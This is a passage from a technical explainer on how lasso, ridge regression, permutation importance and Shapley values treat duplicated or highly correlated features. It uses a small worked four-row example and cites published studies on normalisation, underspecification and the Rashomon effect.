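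The middle row of the table is an exception to the idea that the lasso picks one of several correlated features. If two features are equally correlated with the outcome, they enter together and keep equal coefficients at every penalty. Larsson and Wallin (2025) are more careful in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, saying that the lasso selects only one when the correlation and the penalty are large enough. Their version is usually right for near-copies, because c1 and c2 are rarely equal in a sample. In a simulation in the Introduction to Machine Learning slides, five features had the same true coefficient of 0.2, and two of them were strongly correlated, but the lasso removed one of those two early as the penalty increased.

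In *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso*, Pantazis, Lagani and colleagues (2017) say that exact ties rarely occur in real datasets and that near-ties are a more practical problem. They treat two solutions as equivalent if their errors on the data differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and they found several equivalent solutions in a number of real datasets. They think it is misleading to give a domain expert one set of features and call the rest irrelevant when other sets predict equally well. One of the other sets might also be cheaper to measure.

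However, their method can miss models that use a near-copy instead, because to keep the models small, it varies only the coefficients that are nonzero in the original lasso solution. In the example with c2 = 0.89, replacing (0.80, 0) with (0, 0.80) raises the root mean squared error by only about 4%. But the method would not find this alternative at any tolerance, because x2 has a coefficient of zero in the original solution.

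### Scale and normalisation

If two copies are in different units, the tie disappears. Suppose x2 = k·x1 with k greater than 1. The lasso then puts all the weight on x2, because x2 can make the same predictions with a smaller coefficient and therefore a smaller penalty. If x2 is 2z in the four-row example, the lasso coefficients at λ₁ = 0.1 are 0 for x1 and 1.475 for x2, equivalent to a weight of 2.95 on z. Ridge regression would give both columns nonzero coefficients.

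The solver may not reach this solution when the scales are very close. Suppose x2 is 1.001 times x1, so the exact solution puts all the weight on x2. If coordinate descent updates x1 first, it gives x1 a coefficient of 2.9 and then moves only about 0.0001 of it to x2 on each pass. Under scikit-learn's documented default stopping rule, changes this small end the fit after the second pass, with nearly all the weight still on x1. Column order can therefore determine the reported coefficients even when the lasso has a unique solution.

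The result depends on how the analyst normalises the features. For example, a table might list temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, ranging from 0 to 30 °C (32 to 86 °F), and the model might have an unpenalised intercept. Without normalisation, Fahrenheit gets all the weight, because its values vary 1.8 times as much. If the analyst instead divides each column by its largest absolute value, another common method, Celsius runs from 0 to 1 and Fahrenheit only from 0.37 to 1, so Celsius gets all the weight. Standardising makes the columns identical, so the split depends on the algorithm. The Introduction to Machine Learning slides warn that when features are highly correlated, changing a unit can cause the lasso to drop one of them.

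Larsson and Wallin compared standardisation with division by the largest absolute value on four real datasets, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. The results differed most on a dataset about chemicals that inhibit an enzyme, where the five features with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of zero under the other method. On a housing dataset, one of the top five dropped to zero. These datasets differ in many ways besides collinearity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from correlated features.

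Normalisation also affects the selection of features that are not correlated with any others. Larsson and Wallin focus on features that take only the values 0 and 1. If a share q of the values are ones, the feature's variance is v = q(1 − q). Suppose the analyst centres the feature and divides it by a number d before fitting, and then converts the coefficient back to the original units. If the feature is uncorrelated with the rest, has a true coefficient β greater than zero and there is no noise, the lasso coefficient is

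β − λ₁·d/v

or zero if this is negative. For β = 1 and λ₁ = 0.1, the results are:

| Divisor d | Half ones | 1% ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two features have the same effect on the outcome, but the lasso drops the rare one if the features are unscaled or standardised in the ordinary way. Larsson and Wallin found the same pattern in simulations with 500 rows and 1,000 features. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave a coefficient of zero to the most unbalanced of the 20 relevant features. Dividing by the variance removes this bias, but it makes the coefficients of rare features vary more from sample to sample.

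## Can two models predict the same and rank features differently?

Two models can make the same predictions and still rank features differently, but they may agree only on some inputs, or only approximately. Any two lasso solutions at the same penalty agree exactly on the rows used to fit them. A lasso model and a ridge model usually agree only approximately, and more closely as their penalties shrink. No two linear models with different coefficients agree on every possible input, because raising one feature by one unit while holding the others fixed changes the prediction by that feature's coefficient. Models that agree while two columns are identical can therefore make very different predictions once the columns differ.

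### All lasso solutions fit the data identically

Ryan Tibshirani proves that for any dataset and any penalty strength, all lasso solutions have the same fitted values, which are the predictions for the rows used in fitting. Suppose two solutions had different fitted values. The model halfway between them has the average of their coefficients and therefore the average of their predictions. Squared error is strictly convex in the predictions, so the halfway model's error is lower than the average of their errors. The L1 penalty is convex, so the halfway model's penalty is at most the average of their penalties. Since both solutions minimize the lasso objective, the halfway model's objective would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

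Equal fitted values mean equal squared errors. Since the objectives are equal too, all the solutions have the same sum of absolute coefficients whenever λ₁ is positive. The proof also works for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, because the error there is also strictly convex in the predictions.

Solutions that make the same predictions can rank features differently. In the four-row example at λ₁ = 0.1, the solutions (2.9, 0, 1.9), (0, 2.9, 1.9) and (1.45, 1.45, 1.9) make identical predictions, but the largest coefficient belongs to x1 in the first, x2 in the second and w in the third. Tibshirani reviews a result that limits how much the solutions can differ. For almost every outcome, the features selected by one solution have the same set of linear combinations as those selected by another. In the example, every solution includes w and at least one of x1 and x2, the two copies of z.

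### Lasso and ridge agree more closely as penalties shrink

With both penalties at 0.1, the predictions for the four rows are:

| Row | y | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.04 |
| 4 | −5 | −4.8 | −4.68 |

The lasso explains 99.8% of the outcome's variance and ridge regression 99.6%. But if the solver puts all the shared weight on x1, the lasso coefficients are (2.9, 0, 1.9), which rank x1 first, w second and x2 last. The ridge coefficients are (1.429, 1.429, 1.818), which rank w first, with x1 and x2 tied for second.

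Lowering the penalties brings the two models' predictions closer together, but the models still rank the features differently. When both penalties fall from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap between the predictions for row 1 falls from 0.125 to 0.015, while the gap between x1's coefficients in the two models rises slightly, from 1.471 to 1.497. In the ridge model, w has the largest coefficient at every penalty below 1.

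As λ₁ and λ₂ approach zero, the two models' predictions on the fitted rows converge to the same values for any dataset. Ridge regression tends to the least-squares solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) calls "ridgeless" least squares. Tibshirani proves that the extended LARS solution tends to a least-squares solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. All least-squares solutions have the same fitted values, by the convexity argument above with λ₁ = 0. For the four rows, the ridge limit is (1.5, 1.5, 2), whose absolute coefficients sum to 5, as do those of (3, 0, 2).

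Analysts rarely use penalties that small on noisy data, but models with similar accuracy can rank features differently at ordinary penalties too. In Kremers's simulation with a duplicated first feature, the lasso explained 54.2% of the variance in the fitted data and ridge regression 54.6%. The lasso gave the original column its largest coefficient, 0.819, and the copy its eighth largest, 0.051. Ridge regression ranked the two columns fourth and fifth, although the feature had ranked first in the ridge model before Kremers duplicated it. All the features had the same range, so differences in units don't explain the different rankings.

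### Exact agreement at positive penalties

The lasso and ridge regression can also make exactly the same predictions with nonzero penalties. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, coordinate descent gives the lasso solution (2, 0, 1), and the ridge solution is (1, 1, 1). Both predict 3, 1, −1 and −3.

This kind of match requires something unusual of the ridge coefficients. For each feature, let gⱼ be the average product of the feature with the model's errors, (1/n) Σ xⱼ(y − ŷ). At the minimum of each objective,

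lasso: gⱼ = λ₁ if bⱼ > 0, gⱼ = −λ₁ if bⱼ < 0, and |gⱼ| ≤ λ₁ if bⱼ = 0

ridge: gⱼ = λ₂bⱼ

If the two models make the same predictions, they have the same errors and so the same gⱼ. Every feature with a nonzero lasso coefficient must then have a ridge coefficient of size λ₁/λ₂, and no other feature can have a larger one. Ridge regression therefore ranks all the features that the lasso uses as tied for first, however much their lasso coefficients differ. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the lasso gives x1 twice the weight of w, but their ridge coefficients are equal in size.

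In the four-row example, only this pair of penalties gives an exact match. The ridge coefficient is 3/(2 + λ₂) for each copy and 2/(1 + λ₂) for w, and these are equal only at λ₂ = 1. The copies' lasso total, 3 − λ₁, must then equal 2, so λ₁ = 1. (A lasso penalty of 2 or more removes w, which ridge regression never does.) If the dataset contained z only once, no pair of positive penalties would give an exact match, because the ridge coefficient of z would always exceed that of w.

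It is much easier to make the two models' predictions match when the outcome depends on a single quantity. If y were 3z, a lasso penalty of 0.1 would give the coefficients (2.9, 0, 0), a ridge penalty of about 0.069 would give (1.45, 1.45, 0), and both models would predict ±2.9. With several relevant features, the predictions are usually close, but an exact match would be a coincidence.

### When the copies come apart

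Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors that agreed throughout the training data. On a new row, one sensor fails, so x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The pair contributes 3 to the prediction under the fit (3, 0, 2), 0 under (1.5, 1.5, 2), and −3 under (0, 3, 2). If w is 1, the three predictions are 5, 2 and −1.

The reason is visible in the identity

b1·x1 + b2·x2 = (b1 + b2)(x1 + x2)/2 + (b1 − b2)(x1 − x2)/2

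In the training data, x1 − x2 is always zero, so the second term is zero for any coefficients. When the sensors disagree, the prediction also depends on b1 − b2. The training data doesn't determine that difference, so its value comes from the penalty or the solver.

The better fit depends on which sensor failed. If x2 is wrong, z is 1 and the outcome is 5, so (3, 0, 2) is exact and (1.5, 1.5, 2) is off by 3. If x1 is wrong, z is −1 and the outcome is −1, so the errors are 6 and 3. If the two failures are equally likely, the mean squared error is 18 for (3, 0, 2) and 9 for (1.5, 1.5, 2). The ratio is the same for small faults. Independent errors of variance v in the two sensors add (b1² + b2²)·v to the variance of the prediction, which is 9v for (3, 0, 2) and 4.5v for (1.5, 1.5, 2). An analyst who knows that x1 is the more reliable sensor might still reasonably prefer (3, 0, 2).

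In *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Ali and Tibshirani (2018) give the same warning for a family of methods that includes the lasso. All solutions have the same fitted values, but their predictions for a new input may be very different.

Copies can also stop matching because someone acts on the model. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* (Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that predict complications of radiotherapy from the doses to nearby organs, which are strongly correlated. Clinicians use such models to adjust treatment plans, so a zero coefficient for an organ could lead them to direct more radiation there, even if that raises the risk. The zero coefficient didn't hurt predictions for past patients, because the dose to that organ moved with the others, but the new plan breaks that correlation.

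Ecologists call a change in the correlations among features between training and new data a collinearity shift. Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, measured its effect on Maxent, a widely used method for predicting where species live. They modelled 31 mammal species from climate variables and tested some of the models on regions away from the training data. Larger collinearity shifts were associated with worse performance, but excluding highly correlated variables beforehand made no significant difference. The sensor example illustrates how this second result can arise, although it uses linear regression rather than Maxent. Dropping x2 leaves a model that relies entirely on x1, just as (3, 0, 2) does.

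### Why held-out accuracy can't settle it

People usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data. If that data comes from the same source as the training data, x1 equals x2 there too, so every way of splitting the same total weight between them gives the same error.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a modelling procedure underspecified when it could return many models with similar held-out accuracy. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the length of an infection. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus one over the length of infection. A transmission rate of 0.2 per day with ten-day infections and a rate of 0.6 with two-day infections both give growth of 0.1 per day. But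 the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the fitting routine's starting values affected which forecast it produced, as with coordinate descent on identical features.

Their genetic example is closer to the lasso. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear, so researchers often group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The models had similar accuracy on both training and held-out British data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy on British data barely predicted its accuracy on the other group (the rank correlation was 0.135). The wide spread shows that the choice among near-copies mattered, because a population difference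 that affected all the models alike would have lowered their accuracy by similar amounts.

Leeuwenberg and colleagues found the same problem in simulations based on data from 740 head-and-neck cancer patients. They compared eight methods, including the lasso and ridge regression, at low and high collinearity. Collinearity had no visible effect on any measure of predictive performance, but it made the selected features less stable when they repeated the model-building on new samples, especially for the lasso. Ridge regression was among the most stable methods.

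### The Rashomon effect

Duplicated columns are an extreme case of the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman defined in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) as the existence of many different equations with about the same minimum error. He named it after a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell very different stories about it.

Breiman's main illustration is a linear regression with 30 candidate features. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them, and many of the resulting models usually have errors within 1% of the best. He wrote out the equations for three such models. Only one feature, x8, appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about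 equal test error.

D'Amour (2021) argues in *Revisiting Rashomon* that this ambiguity has grown over the past decade of machine learning even as models became more accurate, because the gains came from larger models with more ways to predict well. The four rows show on a small scale that accuracy doesn't remove the ambiguity, since infinitely many models fit them with no error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the effect mainly to noise in outcomes, which makes many models look equally good, but a duplicated column has the same result without noise, as in the four rows.

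*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes solution-space multiplicity, where there are many good models, from predictive multiplicity, where good models disagree about individual cases. While x1 equals x2, the four-row example has unlimited solution-space multiplicity but no predictive multiplicity. This limits how much Breiman's remedy, combining many competing models, can help here. Averaging the lasso fits (2.9, 0, 1.9) and (0, 2.9, 1.9) gives (1.45, 1.45, 1.9), another lasso solution with the same predictions. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) similarly objects to combining models in general, because many different combinations may fit equally well.

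Feature rankings can also differ greatly between more complex models. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compared the rankings from similarly accurate scene-understanding models using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.32 for one type of model and no more than 0.14 for graph neural networks.

Two models can make the same prediction on every input and still get different importance scores. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two decision trees that both predict "yes" only when two conditions hold, but check them in opposite orders. A common importance score based on the order of the checks favours a different feature in each tree. Scores computed only from a model's predictions, such as permutation importance, are the same for both trees. But the linear models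 with coefficients (3, 0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 2) are different functions that agree only where x1 equals x2, so even a score computed only from predictions can differ between them if it uses rows where x1 and x2 are unequal.

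## What does permutation importance report for copies?

Permutation importance is the rise in a fitted model's error from shuffling one feature's values across rows. For a linear model, the score grows with the square of the coefficient, so it ranks copies by the same arbitrary split as the coefficients, with wider gaps. In the four-row example, the fit (3, 0, 2) gives x1, x2 and w scores of 18, 0 and 8, while (1.5, 1.5, 2) gives them 4.5, 4.5 and 8.

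### From coefficients to scores

Leo Breiman introduced the score in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any fitted model:

1. Compute the model's mean squared error on a set of rows.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, leaving the outcome and the other columns in place.
3. Compute the error of the same model on the altered rows, without refitting it.
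4. Subtract the first error from the second.

A single shuffle can mislead, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, recommends averaging the scores from several. Under the fit (3, 0, 2), each row where x1 changes sign has an error of 6. A random shuffle changes the sign of x1 in none of the four rows with probability 1/6, in two with probability 2/3 and in all four with probability 1/6. The score from one shuffle is therefore 0, 18 or 36, with an average of 18.

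The average has a simple formula for any linear model. Take a standardised feature with coefficient b. Write x for its value in some row, x′ for the value that the shuffle puts there, and e for the model's original error in that row. The new error is e + b(x − x′), and its square is

e² + 2b·e(x − x′) + b²(x − x′)²

The first term is the original squared error, so the other two make up the rise. Averaged over all shuffles, x′ is zero in every row, because the feature has mean 0. The second term therefore averages 2b·g, where g is again the average product of the feature with the errors. In the third term, x² and x′² each average 1 and the cross term averages zero, which leaves 2b². The expected score is

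2b² + 2b·g

In least squares, g is zero for every feature, so the score is 2b², or 2b² times the feature's variance if it isn't standardised. This is Theorem 1 of *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), which uses sums over rows instead of means. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) had already proved a version for the true regression function when it is a sum of functions of one feature each. Each feature's score is then twice the variance of its function.

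Penalised models have an extra term, because shrinking a coefficient leaves some of the feature's signal in the errors. By the earlier conditions for the minimum of each objective, b·g is λ₁|b| for the lasso and λ₂b² for ridge regression. On the training rows, the scores are therefore

lasso: 2b² + 2λ₁|b|

ridge: 2b² + 2λ₂b²

For the four rows, the formulas give:

| Fit | x1 | x2 | w |
|---|---|---|---|
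| Limit of light penalties, (3, 0, 2) | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| Limit of light penalties, (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Lasso at λ₁ = 0.1, (2.9, 0, 1.9) | 17.40 | 0 | 7.60 |
| Ridge at λ₂ = 0.1, (1.429, 1.429, 1.818) | 4.49 | 4.49 | 7.27 |

All these scores rise with the absolute size of the coefficient, so on the training rows they rank standardised features in the same order as the coefficients do. At penalties of 1, the lasso coefficients are (2, 0, 1) and the ridge coefficients are (1, 1, 1). The two fits make identical predictions, but the scores are 12, 0 and 4 for the lasso and 4, 4 and 4 for ridge regression.

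Definitions of permutation importance vary between papers. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* gives an equivalent formula for linear models, except that it never pairs a row with its own value, which multiplies the score by n/(n − 1). With four rows, a score of 18 becomes 24. The paper also mainly uses the ratio of the two errors rather than their difference, and the ratio is undefined for a model that fits perfectly.

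### Each of m copies scores 1/m² as much

When m copies share a total weight equally, each has 1/m of the coefficient and therefore 1/m² of the score. In the limit of a light ridge penalty, the four-row example gives:

| Copies of z | Coefficient of each | Score of each | Sum of the copies' scores | Score of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 8 |
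| 10 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 8 |

The model relies on z equally in every row of this table. An analyst who noticed the duplication could add the copies' coefficients and still get 3. Adding the permutation scores doesn't recover the total, because their sum shrinks as the number of copies grows.

Gregorutti and colleagues derived the same pattern for near-copies. Suppose p standardised features all have correlation c with one another and τ with the outcome. Each then scores

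2(τ/(1 − c + pc))²

As c approaches 1, the denominator approaches p, so each score approaches 1/p² of 2τ², the score one feature would have alone. Gregorutti and colleagues trained random forests on simulated data, and the forests' average scores followed this formula closely, both as the correlation between two features rose and as the number of correlated features grew from 2 to 62.

As a result, a strong feature can fall well down the ranking. In another of their simulations, two features with a correlation of 0.9 were each more closely related to the outcome than any of four independent features. The formula gives each of the pair a score of 0.27 and each of the four a score of 0.72, and the random forest also ranked the four above the pair. After a selection procedure removed one of the pair and recomputed the scores, the other ranked first, and the formula gives it a score of 0.98.

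### Shuffling one copy creates rows that never occur

In the four-row data, x1 always equals x2. Shuffling x1 alone makes them differ in half the rows on average. If row 1 gets x1 = −1 while x2 and w stay at +1, the fit (3, 0, 2) predicts −1 and (1.5, 1.5, 2) predicts 2. The outcome is 5, so the errors are 6 and 3, or 36 and 9 when squared. The unchanged rows have zero error, and averaging over all rows gives the scores of 18 and 4.5.

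The two models make the same prediction for every row in the data, so their scores differ only because of rows like this one. Hooker and Mentch give a more familiar example, a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status means the model has to make predictions for pregnant men.

Shuffling both copies with the same reordering keeps them equal. The score for the pair is then 2(b1 + b2)², which is 18 in both models. The reordering has to be the same because separate shuffles would give 18 for (3, 0, 2) but 13.5 for (1.5, 1.5, 2). Hooker and Mentch point out that the scores of single features don't determine the joint score. Here, the single scores of the copies add up to 18 for (3, 0, 2) and 9 for (1.5, 1.5, 2).

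### Why random forests overrated correlated features

A linear model extends its straight-line pattern to rows unlike any in the data, so its scores still match its coefficients. More flexible models don't necessarily follow a straight line on such rows. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1 in the true equation, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All were independent except x1 and x2, which had a Gaussian copula (correlated normal variables converted to uniform ones) with a correlation of 0.9.

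With 2,000 rows, random forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five had the same coefficient, and often above x9, which had a larger one. Linear models ranked the features correctly. When x1 and x2 were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly.

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 points in which only x1 affected the outcome and x2 was strongly correlated with it. The data lay along a diagonal, with nothing in the corners where one feature is high and the other low. A tree predicts by averaging training outcomes, so in an empty corner it has to use outcomes from one end of the diagonal or the other. In some trees, x2 determined which end, so shuffling x2 changed the forest's predictions although x2 had no effect on the outcome. With neural networks, predictions in the empty corners instead varied widely from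 one trained network to the next, which also raised the scores.

The overrating in this simulation does not contradict the low scores of ridge copies, because the two results use different baselines. Hooker and Mentch kept the true coefficients of x1 and x2 at 1 while raising the correlation between them. A linear model's scores then stay the same, so a forest that scores the pair higher overrates it relative to those coefficients. Gregorutti and colleagues kept each feature's correlation with the outcome fixed. The coefficients then have to fall as the features become more alike, because the features together explain less than they would if they were independent.

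Both comparisons can apply to one model. In the ten-feature example, dropping x2 and refitting the linear model would raise the coefficient of x1 from 1 to about 1.9 and more than triple x1's score. The original score is correct for a coefficient of 1 but much lower than the score x1 would get without its near-copy.

### Keeping the shuffled rows realistic

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among rows that match on the other features, which avoids creating impossible rows. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes a version of this to measure how much a model relies on information that only one feature provides. In the paper's example, a model predicts promotion from age and accumulated wealth, and the method measures how much the model uses information in wealth that age doesn't supply.

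In the four rows, any rows that match on x2 also match on x1, so shuffling x1 among them changes nothing and x1 scores 0. The same is true of x2. Rows that match on x1 and x2 still contain both values of w, so w scores 8. The models (3, 0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 2) get the same scores because the method only uses rows on which they agree.

With continuous features, exact matches are rare, so the analyst has to estimate how the feature is distributed given the others. One method predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. *xplainfi* offers several alternatives, including one based on random forests that handles mixed data types but takes more computation. Errors in the estimated distribution carry over into the importance scores.

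For normally distributed near-copies with correlation ρ in an otherwise independent set of features, a linear model's conditional score is 2b²(1 − ρ²). This is 19% of the ordinary score at a correlation of 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that if a model uses both of two strongly correlated features, the ordinary permutation score of each need not approach zero as the correlation approaches 1. It calls this a fault because, it argues, a redundant feature's importance should collapse.

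Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, take the opposite view. They consider underestimating important features as serious a problem as extrapolating, and they warn that conditional scores can rank a feature with a tiny coefficient above two correlated features with large ones. The four rows support their warning, because an analyst who deleted every feature with a conditional score of 0 would delete both copies of z, raising the mean squared error from 0 to 9.

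### Dropping a feature and refitting

Another method, often called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), deletes a feature, refits the model and measures how much the error rises. Without x1, x2 takes over its weight and the new model fits equally well, so x1 scores 0. x2 scores 0 for the same reason. Without w, the best model is ŷ = 3z, which has an error of 2w and a mean squared error of 4, so w scores 4.

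Deleting w gives it half the score that shuffling does, because deletion only removes w's contribution to the prediction, while shuffling also adds a wrong contribution of the same average size. Hooker and Mentch's Theorem 2 shows that this relationship holds approximately for least-squares models in general. The conditional score is about twice the drop-and-refit score, so the two methods nearly always rank features in the same order.

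A ridge penalty changes the result slightly, because it shrinks the total weight on z more when only one copy is left. At λ₂ = 0.1, deleting a copy raises the mean squared error by 0.054, whereas with the lasso it does not raise the error at all.

Refitting avoids extrapolation, but the score no longer describes a single model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* calls this score "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models that share only a fitting procedure. Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, use data from an HIV vaccine trial to study importance to the prediction task rather than to a given model. This kind of importance can help trial investigators decide which measurements are worth collecting. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*,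 recommend the drop-and-refit approach for deciding whether to add a measurement to those already available. A score of 0 is correct for that purpose, because a second copy of z is not worth collecting.

The choice of method can change conclusions on real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation, but quite low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest before measuring the error.

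### Recent proposals

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods meant to make conditional shuffling more realistic, since shuffling prediction errors can still produce values outside a feature's possible range. The main method first converts each feature to a normal scale using the ranks of its values. It then predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. If a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. The second method uses the same conversion but generates the new values as knockoffs, which are artificial features designed to imitate the originals' correlations.

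They tested both methods on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature example. The correct conditional score for x1 and x2 was 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.167 when the features were independent. Both methods came close to the correct scores for linear models and neural networks, but their results for random forests varied more. The correct scores illustrate Zhu and Apley's complaint, because x7 scored 0.044, more than x1 or x2, even though its coefficient is half as large.

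The effect was much larger in a linear regression with interaction terms that predicted Boston house values. Ordinary permutation gave the share of land zoned for large lots a score of about 220. That score can't be realistic, because with independent features and a perfect model, no score can exceed twice the outcome's variance, or about 169 here. The main method reduced the score to 0.72, but the knockoff method reduced it only to 54. Nobody knows the true scores for these data, so the experiment can't show which method is closer. A random forest's scores changed much less, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and so can't produce extreme predictions.

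Neither method is meant to divide credit between copies. When x1 and x2 are exact copies, the first method predicts x1 perfectly from x2, so it has no errors to shuffle and gives both features a score of 0.

Zhu and Apley try to avoid both extrapolation and low scores for correlated features. Their method changes a feature in small steps near real data points, adds up the resulting changes in the prediction along paths through the data, and scores the feature by the variance of the totals. For a linear model with standardised features, the score is b², so it ranks features by the size of their coefficients. The copies would therefore still rank differently under the coefficients (3, 0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 2). Zhu and Apley regard ranking by coefficient size as an advantage, since they want to describe the fitted model.

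Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, raise the scores of correlated features differently. To score a feature, they remove the features correlated with it, then compare the accuracy of a forest trained with the feature to that of one trained without it. The same comparison in the four-row example, with least squares in place of a forest, gives each copy a score of 9 and w a score of 4. Each copy gets full credit for z, so that credit is counted twice.

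Zhou and colleagues applied the method to seven measurements of wheat kernels, used to identify three varieties. The scores for area, perimeter and groove length rose substantially, while the score for asymmetry, which was nearly uncorrelated with the rest, didn't change. Compactness, which is a function of area and perimeter, rose from almost zero to a small positive score. They judged these corrections by what is known about wheat seeds and did not test them in a simulation where the true importances were known. They acknowledge that the method can slightly overestimate a feature's importance, because the features it removes carry information of their own.

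## What do Shapley values report for copies?

A feature's Shapley value is its average added contribution to a prediction, over all orders in which the features could become known. For copies, the result depends on how the calculation fills in the unknown features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features, and for a linear model it gives copies scores in proportion to their coefficients. The conditional version fills them in from their distribution given the known features, and always gives copies equal scores.

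In the four-row example, the interventional scores of x1, x2 and w have average sizes of 3, 0 and 2 for the fit (3, 0, 2), and 1.5, 1.5 and 2 for the fit (1.5, 1.5, 2). The conditional scores have average sizes of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 for both fits.

### Averaging over orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. It requires a function v that gives the payoff v(S) for every subset S of the players. The players join one at a time, each receives the rise in payoff on joining, and the Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all orders. With p players, the value for player j is

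φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of player orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three players, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two players alone, and 1/3 for both together.

Shapley values explain a prediction by treating the features as players, with v(S) as the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. When no features are known, v(S) is the average prediction, which is 0 in the four-row example. When all features are known, v(S) is the actual prediction, which is 5 in row 1.

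For the fit (3, 0, 2), if knowing one copy of z is enough to infer the other, the first copy to appear raises the expected prediction by 3, the second adds nothing, and w always adds 2.

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds | w adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, w | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| x1, w, x2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| x2, x1, w | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| x2, w, x1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| w, x1, x2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| w, x2, x1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
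| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

However, this model multiplies x2 by zero, so one could equally argue that learning x2 adds nothing in any order. Then x1 adds 3 in all six orders, and the scores are 3, 0 and 2.

The model needs a number for every feature, so it makes no prediction for a row in which x1 is missing. The analyst therefore has to choose a value function, the rule that defines the model's output when only some features are known.

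There are many possible choices of v. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions an older one that ranks features over a whole dataset. It sets v(S) to the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression on the features in S explains. In the four rows, z explains 9/13 of the variance and w explains 4/13. Each copy gets half of z's share, 4.5/13, which is slightly more than w's. The equal split in the table above puts both copies below w because it compares half of 3 with 2 instead of half of 9 with 4.

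### Interventional scores follow the coefficients

The interventional value function is the model's average prediction when the known features are fixed at their values in the row and the unknown ones are drawn from the whole dataset. Many papers call it the marginal version.

For row 1, v({x1}) is the average prediction when x1 stays at +1 and x2 and w are taken from each of the four rows in turn. The fit (3, 0, 2) predicts 5, 1, 5 and 1, which average 3. The fit (1.5, 1.5, 2) predicts 5, 1, 2 and −2, which average 1.5. The two models differ only in the last two predictions, where x1 is +1 and x2 is −1. Shapley values, like permutation importance, therefore depend on rows that never occur in the data.

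For a linear model, the score has a simple formula, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call Linear SHAP:

φⱼ = bⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

When feature j's value is learned, it replaces the feature's average in the expected prediction. This changes the expected prediction by the same amount whatever else is known, so the feature's contribution is the same in every order. A least-squares fit of (5, −2, 2) gets scores of 5, −2 and 2 in row 1.

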